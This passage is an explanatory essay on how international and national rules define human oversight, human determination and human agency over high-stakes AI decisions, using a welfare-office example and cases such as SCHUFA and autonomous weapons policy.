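# Human oversight and human determination in high-stakes AI systems, and how they relate to human agency

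## What the three terms mean and where they come from

Human oversight, human determination and human agency are terms from the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. Governments and international bodies use them to set out what people should still do, and be able to do, when AI is used in important decisions. The terms matter most for high-stakes systems, whose errors can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, livelihood or rights. Examples include software that reads medical scans, scores people for credit, directs police patrols or selects targets in war. The three terms have different meanings, though official texts often blur them. Determination concerns who makes a decision, oversight concerns who monitors and corrects a system, and agency is the human capacity that both need and should protect.

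Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to review its disability files, and the system recommends ending payments to a claimant who missed a medical review and worked part-time for a few weeks. The recommendation appears on a caseworker's screen. If the payments continue until the caseworker signs off on ending them, the caseworker decides, at least on paper. If they stop on the first of the month unless the caseworker objects, the software has in effect decided, and the caseworker only had a chance to intervene. The person watching the system may be the same caseworker, or a supervisor who never sees this file but notices that claimants with fluctuating illnesses lose their benefits far more often than others do. The caseworker's agency is at stake if the recommendation displaces their own judgement of the file. The claimant never used the system, but their agency is at stake too, because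 they may soon have much less say over where to live and how to get treatment.

### What UNESCO wrote

"Human oversight and determination" is the heading of one of the ten principles in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily. Neither of the two paragraphs under the heading contains the word "determination".

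Under paragraph 35, states should make sure that ethical and legal responsibility can be traced, at every stage of an AI system's life, to an identifiable human being or existing legal entity. Oversight therefore refers "not only to individual human oversight, but to inclusive public oversight". No caseworker can answer alone for a system from its design to its retirement, so public bodies have to be involved, even if one attentive caseworker might be enough to catch a wrong recommendation before the money stops. Under paragraph 62, which lists welfare among the uses that are sensitive for human rights, states should have oversight authorities, such as data protection authorities, monitor the social and economic impact of such systems.

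Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", but the decision to cede control, in limited contexts, remains theirs, and an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. As a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions. The decision to cede control would be a very thin account of human determination, because somebody decided to build every automated system and somebody else decided to switch it on. If that were enough, a welfare office could let its software stop every payment without anyone looking at a file, and still claim that humans had determined the outcome.

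The phrase "final human determination" appears earlier, in paragraph 26, under a different principle ("Proportionality and Do No Harm"). It applies to decisions whose impact is understood to be "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and to those that may involve life and death. UNESCO used the noun once more, in paragraph 29, on remedies against "biased algorithmic determination", where an algorithm does the determining. The heading joins oversight and determination, but the text defines neither. Paragraph 35 extends the reach of oversight without explaining what an overseer does, and paragraph 26 doesn't explain what determination consists of. "Final" could mean the last step before a decision takes effect or the last word after an appeal, and the difference matters to a claimant who cannot pay the rent while an appeal is pending.

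The two paragraphs on life and death also differ slightly, since paragraph 26 allows no exceptions and paragraph 36 leaves room for some with the words "as a rule". The looser wording is probably more realistic, because a car's automatic emergency braking can be a matter of life and death, and no human could make the decision in time.

### How the wording changed

The drafting history shows some of the intent. A group of 24 experts appointed by UNESCO's Director-General produced a first version in spring 2020, received more than 50,000 comments from a public consultation, and issued UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that September. In that draft, final human determination applied only to life and death decisions, and the words about irreversible effects came later.

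For the disability claimant this is a large change. Stopping the benefit would hardly have counted under the draft, since few people would call it a life and death decision, but there is at least an argument that it counts under the final text. The decision is in one sense easy to reverse, because the office can repay the missed money, but repayment cannot undo an eviction or a break in the claimant's medical treatment. UNESCO supplied no test for "difficult to reverse", so lawyers for the office and the claimant would argue over whether the phrase covers only the payment or also the consequences of losing it.

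Paragraph 36 also changed. In the draft, humans "would have to rely" on AI systems for reasons of efficacy; in the final text, they "would choose to rely" on them. An office with ten thousand files and six caseworkers could have cited the old wording, because it had no alternative. The new wording makes reliance a choice, and people can ask whoever makes it to justify it. The final text also adds the sentence about not ceding life and death decisions. In paragraph 35, "public oversight" became "inclusive public oversight". The draft's general requirement that responsibility "must always be possible to attribute" became a weaker one, that member states "should" make sure it is possible.

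Between the two versions, 48 member states sent written comments on the draft, and delegates later spent twelve days on paragraphs 26 to 134, for which they had received over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The delegates agreed to keep a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, on the recorded grounds that it would "uphold the principle of human oversight and determination". Japan thought it unwise to rule the idea out. Legal personality concerns who is answerable rather than who monitors a system, so accountability seems to have been a large part of what these delegates meant by the phrase.

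UNESCO's Recommendation uses "agency" to mean a human capacity in only two places. Paragraph 2 contains a warning that AI could, in the long term, challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", and lists agency among the resulting concerns, alongside autonomy, worth and dignity. Paragraph 32 describes privacy as essential to protecting human dignity, autonomy and agency. Neither passage mentions oversight or determination. The closest the Recommendation comes to connecting them with agency is a request in paragraph 51 for research into how AI recommendations affect people's "decision-making autonomy". It contains little of the argument that humans should make the gravest decisions because human agency matters, though that argument may well be right.

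### Other pairings of the same words

The term "human determination" was already in use when UNESCO's experts began their work. In October 2018 The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, issued its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Rotenberg (2018), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reported that over 250 organisations and experts had endorsed them. The guidelines include a "Right to Human Determination", under which everyone has the right to "a final determination made by a person". In the guidelines, human determination is an individual right that does not depend on how grave or reversible the decision is.

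The Public Voice coalition conceded in an explanatory memorandum that, despite the breadth of this right, in many cases, such as a self-driving vehicle, nobody can practicably insert a human decision before the automated one. When such a system fails, the right amounts to a requirement that a human assess the outcome. That is a sensible fallback, but it differs from having a human determine what the system does. A person who assesses a crash afterwards may determine who pays for it, for example, but the car has already acted without their decision.

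The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, took up the term the following year. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It originally asked those who build and run AI systems to put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which an OECD commentary explained in brackets as "a 'human in the loop'".

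A group of experts advising the European Commission had chosen a different pair of terms. In the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published in 2019, "human agency and oversight" is a single requirement, one of seven. The opening lines, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces in its guidance for researchers, tie the requirement to respect for human autonomy: AI systems should support people's decision-making by "supporting the user's agency", and should "allow for human oversight". The European text therefore makes explicit the link that is missing from UNESCO's. But the agency it refers to is the user's, and in the welfare office the user is the caseworker, or the office. The claimant doesn't use the system but is an affected person, someone about whom its decision is made. UNESCO's remark about privacy seems to fit the claimant better, since the system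 goes through the claimant's data.

The European experts' guidelines also describe three forms of human oversight, which much of the later writing on the subject repeats. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online summary of the guidelines, defines them. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The experts thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. This last role is close to UNESCO's position that the decision to cede control stays with humans.

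UNESCO's experts knew the OECD and European texts; the preamble to their 2020 draft lists both. For their heading, they took "oversight" from the European pair, "agency and oversight", and "determination" from the OECD text, leaving out "agency". In May 2024 the OECD revised its Recommendation, replacing "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight".

The stated reasons for replacing human determination with human agency and oversight suggest something more modest than a change of doctrine, although the substitution looks like one. OECD (2024), the report that prepared the revision, cited the risk that people would misuse AI systems or use them beyond their intended purpose, by design or by accident, and recommended agency and oversight as a safeguard. It offered no argument about how determining a matter differs from overseeing a system. The substitution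 still has consequences, because having a human in the loop, in the sense of somebody who has to make the decision, demands more than oversight does. The 2024 revision also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, and they can have all of these powers without any person deciding any particular case.

### Gate and switch

The terminology is somewhat inconsistent. For example, it is unclear whether a manager who could overrule a hiring algorithm, but rarely does, is "in the loop" or "on the loop". The manager might be in the loop under the European experts' definition, which requires only that a person can intervene in each decision. The OECD's gloss would make the same manager a case of human determination, which seems wrong if the algorithm's choices go through whenever the manager is away.

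Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define the terms by causes instead of the spatial picture. Their test is, in effect, what happens if the person contributes nothing. A human is in the loop if the decision process cannot effectively produce a decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, but the human can step in to prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself.

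An older way of classifying automated systems does not single out this distinction. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale of automation, running from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This step is the same size as the others on the scale, but Baum and Laux point out that it changes a gate, where the system needs human approval to act, into a switch, where it acts unless a human stops it.

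The difference is easiest to see when the human is short of time. Suppose the welfare system flags 200 claimants in a month and the caseworker gets through 150 files. At level 5, the other 50 keep receiving their money, because the system can't stop payments without the caseworker's approval. At level 6, they lose it although nobody has looked at their cases, because the system stops payments unless the caseworker objects. The software is equally accurate and the caseworker equally diligent in both cases.

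A gate protects people from harmful action but exposes them to harmful delay, so whether to have one depends on which is worse. If the system in the example instead recommended emergency payments to people who have nothing to live on, a backlog at the gate would leave 50 people without money, whereas they would have been paid under a veto window.

A gate also does not guarantee that anyone is thinking. If a process cannot go ahead without a person's signature, that person is a gate, however routine the signing has become, but Baum and Laux are clear that rubber-stamping every output does not make someone an overseer. A switch raises a similar problem, because someone who watches closely and rightly leaves a decision alone makes no causal difference to it. That person would still have vetoed a defective decision, and much of good oversight consists of watching in this way, so counting interventions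 is not enough to judge an overseer.

The test also has to be applied to a specific process, since a single machine may contain several. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. The driver is too slow to be either during emergency braking, but may be able to adjust the sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux call this the anticipatory form of the switch, in which people set limits in advance and revise them after inspecting how the system behaved. The switch also has a delayed form. The supervisor who reads the welfare office's monthly figures can have the software corrected for future claimants, but this month's decisions stand.

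### Working definitions

None of these texts defines all three terms together, so the definitions below are a synthesis. They rely on Baum and Laux's test but sometimes extend it in ways that Baum and Laux might not accept.

Human determination means that a person, not a system, settles a decision by their own judgement. It requires both judgement and a gate, meaning that the decision cannot take effect until the person approves it. A caseworker who signs whatever appears on the screen does not determine a benefit claim, because they exercise no judgement. A caseworker who studies the file carefully and concludes that the claimant is still ill does not determine it either if the payment stopped the night before. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people draw the line in different places, but both conditions must be present in some form.

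Baum and Laux allow that somebody who intervenes becomes causally necessary for that particular outcome, so when a caseworker uses a veto, it seems fair to say that the caseworker has settled that claimant's case. The software still decides the cases of claimants whose files nobody opened. A veto therefore provides human determination in some cases, but it is not enough to meet a rule that guarantees human determination to everyone or in every irreversible decision.

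An appeal is a harder case, because The Public Voice would count human assessment after the event. An appeal is most plausibly a second decision process. If a tribunal hears the claimant and nothing changes until its members rule, they are a gate in that process, and their ruling is a full human determination, though it comes late. A late ruling may be good enough when the original decision can still be put right, but not when it can't. That is a reason to read "final" in UNESCO's paragraph 26 as meaning before the decision takes effect.

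Human oversight is deliberate human monitoring of an AI system, with the ability to intervene, to reduce the risks of its use. The person who does this is an overseer. Typically, the system runs and the overseer steps in when something goes wrong. Baum and Laux make the stronger claim that an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary step in the default decision process, and they read the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act the same way. "Typically" is safer than "never", because in a small office the caseworker who has to sign each decision is often also the only person placed to notice that the software has started to misread a new form. Baum and Laux would call this two roles in one person. They accept that it is sometimes unavoidable but worry about it, because someone who has to sign each decision is part of the process and has less distance from it.

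Human agency is a person's capacity to form their own reasons and intentions and to act on them with effect. Philosophers disagree about what that capacity consists in, but this simple definition is still useful in the welfare office example, where at least the caseworker and the claimant have agency. The caseworker can decide the claim after judging the file carefully, under excellent supervision, and the claimant may still have had no say in the decision.

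## Human determination: decisions a person must make

Legislators who want to reserve certain decisions for a person must specify which decisions, who should make them, when, and what that person has to do for it to count as deciding. Most existing rules define the decisions they cover fairly clearly but are vague about what deciding involves.

Risk is the usual basis for choosing which decisions a person must make. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes three tiers. AI may decide alone in routine matters such as data entry. In moderately risky matters, such as content moderation, it may propose decisions under mandatory human supervision. In high-risk operations, such as those involving surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it may only support the people who make the final determination. The choice of tier can depend on who rates the risk. To a welfare office, wrongly stopping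 one disability payment is a correctable mistake among thousands of files, which suggests the middle tier, but the claimant may need that payment for rent, which suggests the highest. The claimant's view seems the better guide, because the point of reserving a decision for a person is to protect those who bear its consequences.

A rule can require that a decision be made by the holder of a particular office (the US president), a member of a profession (a licensed physician) or simply a human being. The last requirement is the easiest to satisfy and gives the claimant the least assurance because, read literally, it allows an untrained temp to decide. A rule meant to prevent irreversible harm must involve the person before the decision takes effect, not on appeal.

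### When a signature counts as a decision

An auditor can check whether a caseworker's signature is required by finding out whether the software can stop a payment without one. It is harder to check whether the caseworker used judgement, because the signature is the same whether they studied the file or approved the decision without reading it.

In 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection authorities, issued its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating a human role. Human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Baum and Laux similarly write that people need capacities, information and authority as well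 as the right causal position.

In the welfare office, this first requires that the caseworker have access to the facts. If the screen shows the missed medical review but leaves out a hospital letter that explains it, the caseworker may think hard about what is on the screen and still never consider the claimant's actual situation.

The caseworker must also be free to reject the system's recommendation. Formal authority isn't enough if accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes three pages of justification and a conversation with a manager. Liu and Xu add that the person's choice has to shape the outcome. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let the physician change it, and the hospital must act on the changed version.

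The condition that the caseworker have reasons of their own is the hardest to define. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a system from people who form it through the system. A radiologist who reads a mammogram that software has also scanned forms a judgement alongside the system. A surgeon who sees organs through a digital overlay forms a judgement through it, since that judgement could not have the same content without the machine. Human determination is possible in both cases, because even the surgeon still decides where to cut and can explain why. But a caseworker who stops a payment only because the software recommended it has no reason that concerns the claimant.

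A caseworker can sensibly defer to software that is usually right. But the caseworker has then judged whether the software is reliable and let its output settle the claim.

These conditions suggest a test of whether a person's determination is real or nominal. An office could mix invented files into a caseworker's ordinary workload. Some would have the same recommendation but different facts, to check whether the caseworker's decision changes when it should. Others would repeat the same facts with the recommendation reversed, to check whether the decision stays the same. The software is making the decisions if they follow its recommendation whatever the file contains.

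Counting how often the caseworker agrees with the software is a much worse test, because careful and careless caseworkers can have almost the same agreement rate. If the software gets 96 files in 100 right, a caseworker who catches every error will agree with it 96 times, one who catches half the errors will agree 98 times, and one who never opens a file will agree 100 times.

The two checks describe a caseworker's habits and cannot establish what happened in one claimant's case. Courts have to judge that from the circumstances. In April 2023, for example, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after its software had flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

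### Article 22 and the credit score

The Amsterdam judges were applying Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The leading interpretation is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

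The Court treated Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court interpreted Article 22 as requiring the same minimum safeguards in any national law that authorises automated decisions. In all these cases, the system may make the decision first, and a human intervenes later if the person asks.

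Article 22 therefore reserves fewer decisions for people than its opening words suggest. A government could pass a law that lets its welfare office stop payments automatically, provided that claimants could then reach a human. The conditions are tighter for disability files because they contain health data. The claimant must have explicitly consented to the use of that data, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest.

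The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency calculates the probability that a person will repay by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its contractual partners, in this case the lender, made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

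The CJEU held that producing a credit score counts as a decision under the GDPR when a lender draws strongly on that score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly automated, but the Court still had to determine whether the score significantly affected OQ, since the bank, rather than the agency, decided whether to lend to her. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases".

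The Court could have protected OQ in another way, by treating the bank's refusal as automated because its staff merely followed the score. It explained that this would have left a gap. The agency would not have had to explain the logic involved to her, since it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it, since it generally doesn't have that information. The ruling is therefore partly about who can explain a decision, which is separate from who determined it.

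The score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out. The same score could be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it, but only evidence at a bank whose loan officers weigh it against an applicant's payslips and savings. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The Court did not say how much a bank must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly", and a high rate of refusal is ambiguous because careful officers will usually agree with an accurate score. But the Court seems right to have looked past the formal division of labour to what normally determines the outcome. Otherwise any organisation could avoid Article 22 by buying its decisions from another organisation and calling them advice.

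### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain inherited Article 22 from its EU membership and replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Assessing whether involvement is meaningful requires considering, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. This is similar to the CJEU's focus on how strongly a lender draws on a score. The Act lists no other factors, but ministers can make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could provide certainty, but ministers could also use them to classify a superficial review as meaningful.

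The British test is an advance in one respect, because it puts into statute what European authorities had put only into guidance, but failing it now has fewer consequences. If a decision does not use sensitive data, such as health data, organisations may generally automate it even when it has serious effects, as long as they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British loan applicant therefore now mostly has a right to human intervention after the decision, while a disability claimant keeps more of the old protection because the decision uses health data.

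The EU may loosen its rule too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are permissible only under the listed exceptions. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from a general ban. The member states' first compromise appeared to drop the change, and *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this.

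The two wordings are logically equivalent, since allowing a decision "only if" an exception applies and "not unless" one applies permits the same decisions. The wording could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. A less conspicuous change, to when automation counts as "necessary" for a contract, directly affects which decisions are permitted. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if there are other effective and less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal, and a bank that could employ loan officers might struggle to meet that standard. The Commission wanted to make clear that automation can be necessary even when a human could have made the decision.

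The member states kept the clarification about contracts. An April note from the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) negotiations describes a compromise that includes it while preserving the prohibition and the right. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) combines them in the same way. Because a loan is a contract, the clarification probably matters more than the structure for someone in OQ's position.

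The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only then, as White also reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 applies unchanged until those negotiations finish.

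### Medical necessity, nuclear weapons and the use of force

Rules for particular fields can be much more specific. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, AI that health insurers use to review treatment requests may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

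This is a better reservation than Article 22 because it identifies both the person who must decide and the facts that person must examine. It also bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care, the outcomes that hurt patients, but lets it approve treatment, so approvals need not wait for a physician. The law's weakness is that it doesn't set a minimum for how much attention the physician must give each file. An insurer's physician who hardly reads the file breaks the law, but a regulator would have difficulty proving it.

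Governments agree most readily that a person must make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use such weapons. Their statement was political, had no means of verification, and covered only the decision itself. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review goes further, with a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The inclusion of "informing" is important because a president with a few minutes to respond to a machine's warning of an attack may have full authority to decide but no facts except those the machine supplied.

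Outside the nuclear field, the Pentagon's rule is looser. Its Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designers to make autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise that judgement earlier, when sending a weapon into a certain area for a certain time, and the weapon may then select and attack targets by itself. The commander has determined that an attack will take place, but it is much more doubtful that they have determined that a particular truck should be destroyed. That depends on how narrowly they set the limits and how well they knew what was in the area.

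Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents built on language models will deprive even this earlier judgement of substance. Davidovic's main example is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture. A commander could ask such an agent in plain language to find out which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent would decide which sensors to use and which to trust, interpret conflicting reports, and give a probable answer with reasons. It would have made most of the choices on which the commander's judgement depends before the commander judged anything. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with human judgement and control in lethal operations.

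Davidovic concedes that there is little public evidence of how far any military has got with such systems. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does include agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Commanders have always depended on what intelligence officers chose to show them, so the argument may also count against decisions made without AI. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what they left out, and a good officer will know. If an AI agent can't reliably give accurate answers to such questions, the commander who approves the strike lacks access to the facts, much like the caseworker who never saw the hospital letter.

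No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

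A dispute in the United States has raised the question of who may set such limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explained in *Supply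 Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

Those rulings concern security and free speech, and they leave the underlying question open. The government's position has some merit, since an unelected company is an odd body to decide how a country may fight. But it would be stronger if Congress had set the limits itself. Contract terms are a fragile safeguard in any case, because the Pentagon can buy from a supplier that doesn't ask for them.

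### Why reserve a decision at all?

All of these rules assume that it matters whether a person decides. The most common reason is dignity. On this view, a machine cannot appreciate what a life or a livelihood is worth, so letting it decide treats people as objects. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, applied this argument to war in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that a human being somewhere has to "take the decision to initiate lethal force" and so take responsibility for each life lost.

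It's unclear how far reserving a decision for a person protects dignity. A gunner who shells a map reference gives no thought to the individuals there, and a caseworker who signs 200 benefit terminations in a morning gives the claimants no more respect than they would get from a fully automated decision. Dignity seems to require that someone consider the person affected, and a human decision is at most a condition for that. The argument is also stronger for decisions that pass judgement on someone, such as convicting them of a crime or rejecting their account of their own illness, than for calculating a tax refund, which hardly anyone finds demeaning when a computer does it.

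A more practical argument is that people can judge the individual case. SCHUFA's method treats OQ as a member of a group, so a fact peculiar to her can count only if somebody included it in the data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The hospital letter in the claimant's file is the same kind of evidence.

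In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed the research and reported that experts who may depart from a statistical formula tend to find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. This is a serious problem for the general argument that people should be able to override a formula because they can notice facts it omits. The argument still holds where the exceptional fact is clear and the formula could not have included it, which is a reason to give a caseworker the full file and ask which fact in it justifies the departure.

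Responsibility is another reason to have a person decide. The claimant knows whom to ask, and the person deciding has a motive to take care because they will have to answer for the decision. But people can also be responsible for automated decisions, including the officials who bought the software and the managers who chose its settings. Reserving a decision for a person in name only can make matters worse, because a caseworker who had no real influence is blamed instead of those who did. Responsibility is therefore a reason for human determination only when the person really decides. Where only nominal human determination is affordable, it may be better to hold the managers openly responsible.

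The fourth argument is caution, which is the reason for UNESCO's wording about irreversible decisions. If an error can't be undone, waiting for a second judgement usually does less harm than the error would. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning centre, received a computer report of five incoming American missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would hardly have consisted of five missiles. He was using knowledge that was not built into the warning system. One lucky case is weak evidence about officers in general. But software also calls for caution because a single fault can affect every file on the same day, while a tired caseworker makes mistakes one at a time.

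Caution cuts the other way when inaction is what can't be undone, as with emergency braking or emergency payments.

### Huq's objection and the replies

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that the case for a general right to a human decision fails. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines the usual reasons for preferring human decisions to machine ones, including accuracy, fairness and the chance to take part and receive reasons, and finds no consistent human advantage. Human judges are also biased and inconsistent, and the reasons they give may not be their actual reasons. If a machine would treat someone more accurately and fairly, a right to a human decision would leave that person worse off. Huq suggests that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

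In the narrow statistical sense, a credit score is calibrated if about 20% of the applicants it rates at a 20% risk of default do default. Huq means something broader, but the narrow sense explains the appeal of the proposal, because outsiders can check a score's calibration against actual defaults but can't see how a loan officer reached a decision.

There is evidence that algorithms could make some high-stakes decisions better than people do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated using it in place of judges to decide whom to detain before trial. With the algorithm, the city could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without more crime. This was a simulation, and courts also care about things other than predicted crime. Even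 so, the principle that a human should decide does substantial harm to a defendant who is jailed because a judge misread the risk.

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, disagrees. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023), Shany argues that states should recognise such a right. Its defenders can accept that machines can be more accurate and still argue that people are owed more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) gives one reason, which is that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. A judge could one day be a defendant, and a caseworker could fall ill and need benefits, but software cannot be in either position.

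This reply explains why a human decision might have value even when it is no better than an automated one. It doesn't settle how much accuracy anyone should give up for a human decision, and the defendant in jail may reasonably think the loss of accuracy too great. Letting the affected person choose is a partial answer, and Article 22 does this to some extent with its exception for explicit consent. But consent means little if a bank offers an automated decision instantly and a human one only after six weeks.

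A different reply seems stronger, though it applies to fewer decisions. Calibration requires an outcome to check predictions against, such as whether a borrower repays or a defendant appears in court. No later event establishes whether a claimant was ill enough to deserve support, because "ill enough" is a standard that somebody has to interpret and apply. Developers could calibrate the software only against caseworkers' past decisions, including any errors and prejudices in them. Huq's right is most attractive for predictions, because there is much less to calibrate a machine against when a decision depends on what a society owes someone or what a rule should mean in a new case.

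The two rights are also compatible in principle. A claimant could be entitled both to software that meets Huq's standard and to a caseworker who uses it to make the final decision. The rights conflict only when the caseworker's changes make the results worse overall. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer differs between tasks.

### How many decisions?

People who want to reserve some decisions for humans disagree about how many. UNESCO's Recommendation covers those that are irreversible, difficult to reverse or a matter of life and death, whereas The Public Voice would give everyone a right to a human determination. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital took a position between these two. It thought UNESCO's language on life and death was too weak, and wanted "human determinations and oversight"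 wherever AI decisions may produce legal effects or have serious human rights implications.

The proposal is attractive because serious injustice is often neither fatal nor permanent. A test of irreversibility might miss the lasting damage that a wrongful eviction or a wrongly refused visa can do. But "legal effects" is a very broad category that includes parking fines and routine tax assessments. Global Partners Digital didn't explain whether it wanted a person to decide each of these or only to supervise the system that does.

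Suppose a welfare office has six caseworkers and ten thousand files, each needing one decision a month. If a rule required a person to make every decision, caseworkers working 150 hours a month would have a little over five minutes for each, and they would end up signing decisions they had not properly considered. If the rule covered only the 200 cases in which the software recommends stopping a payment, they would have about four and a half hours for each, more than most cases would need. The narrower rule would protect claimants better, at least against losing their payments.

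California's legislators took roughly this approach, requiring a person to make the decisions that go against the patient. The approach doesn't work everywhere, because approval is sometimes the dangerous outcome. Granting a firearms licence or releasing a violent prisoner can endanger people who have no part in the case. If the rule reserved only refusals for a person, software could approve these cases on its own.

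## Human oversight: watching a system and correcting it

Software that is allowed to grant firearms licences or release prisoners by itself still needs a human overseer to notice when it approves the wrong people. A system that only advises a human decision-maker needs an overseer too.

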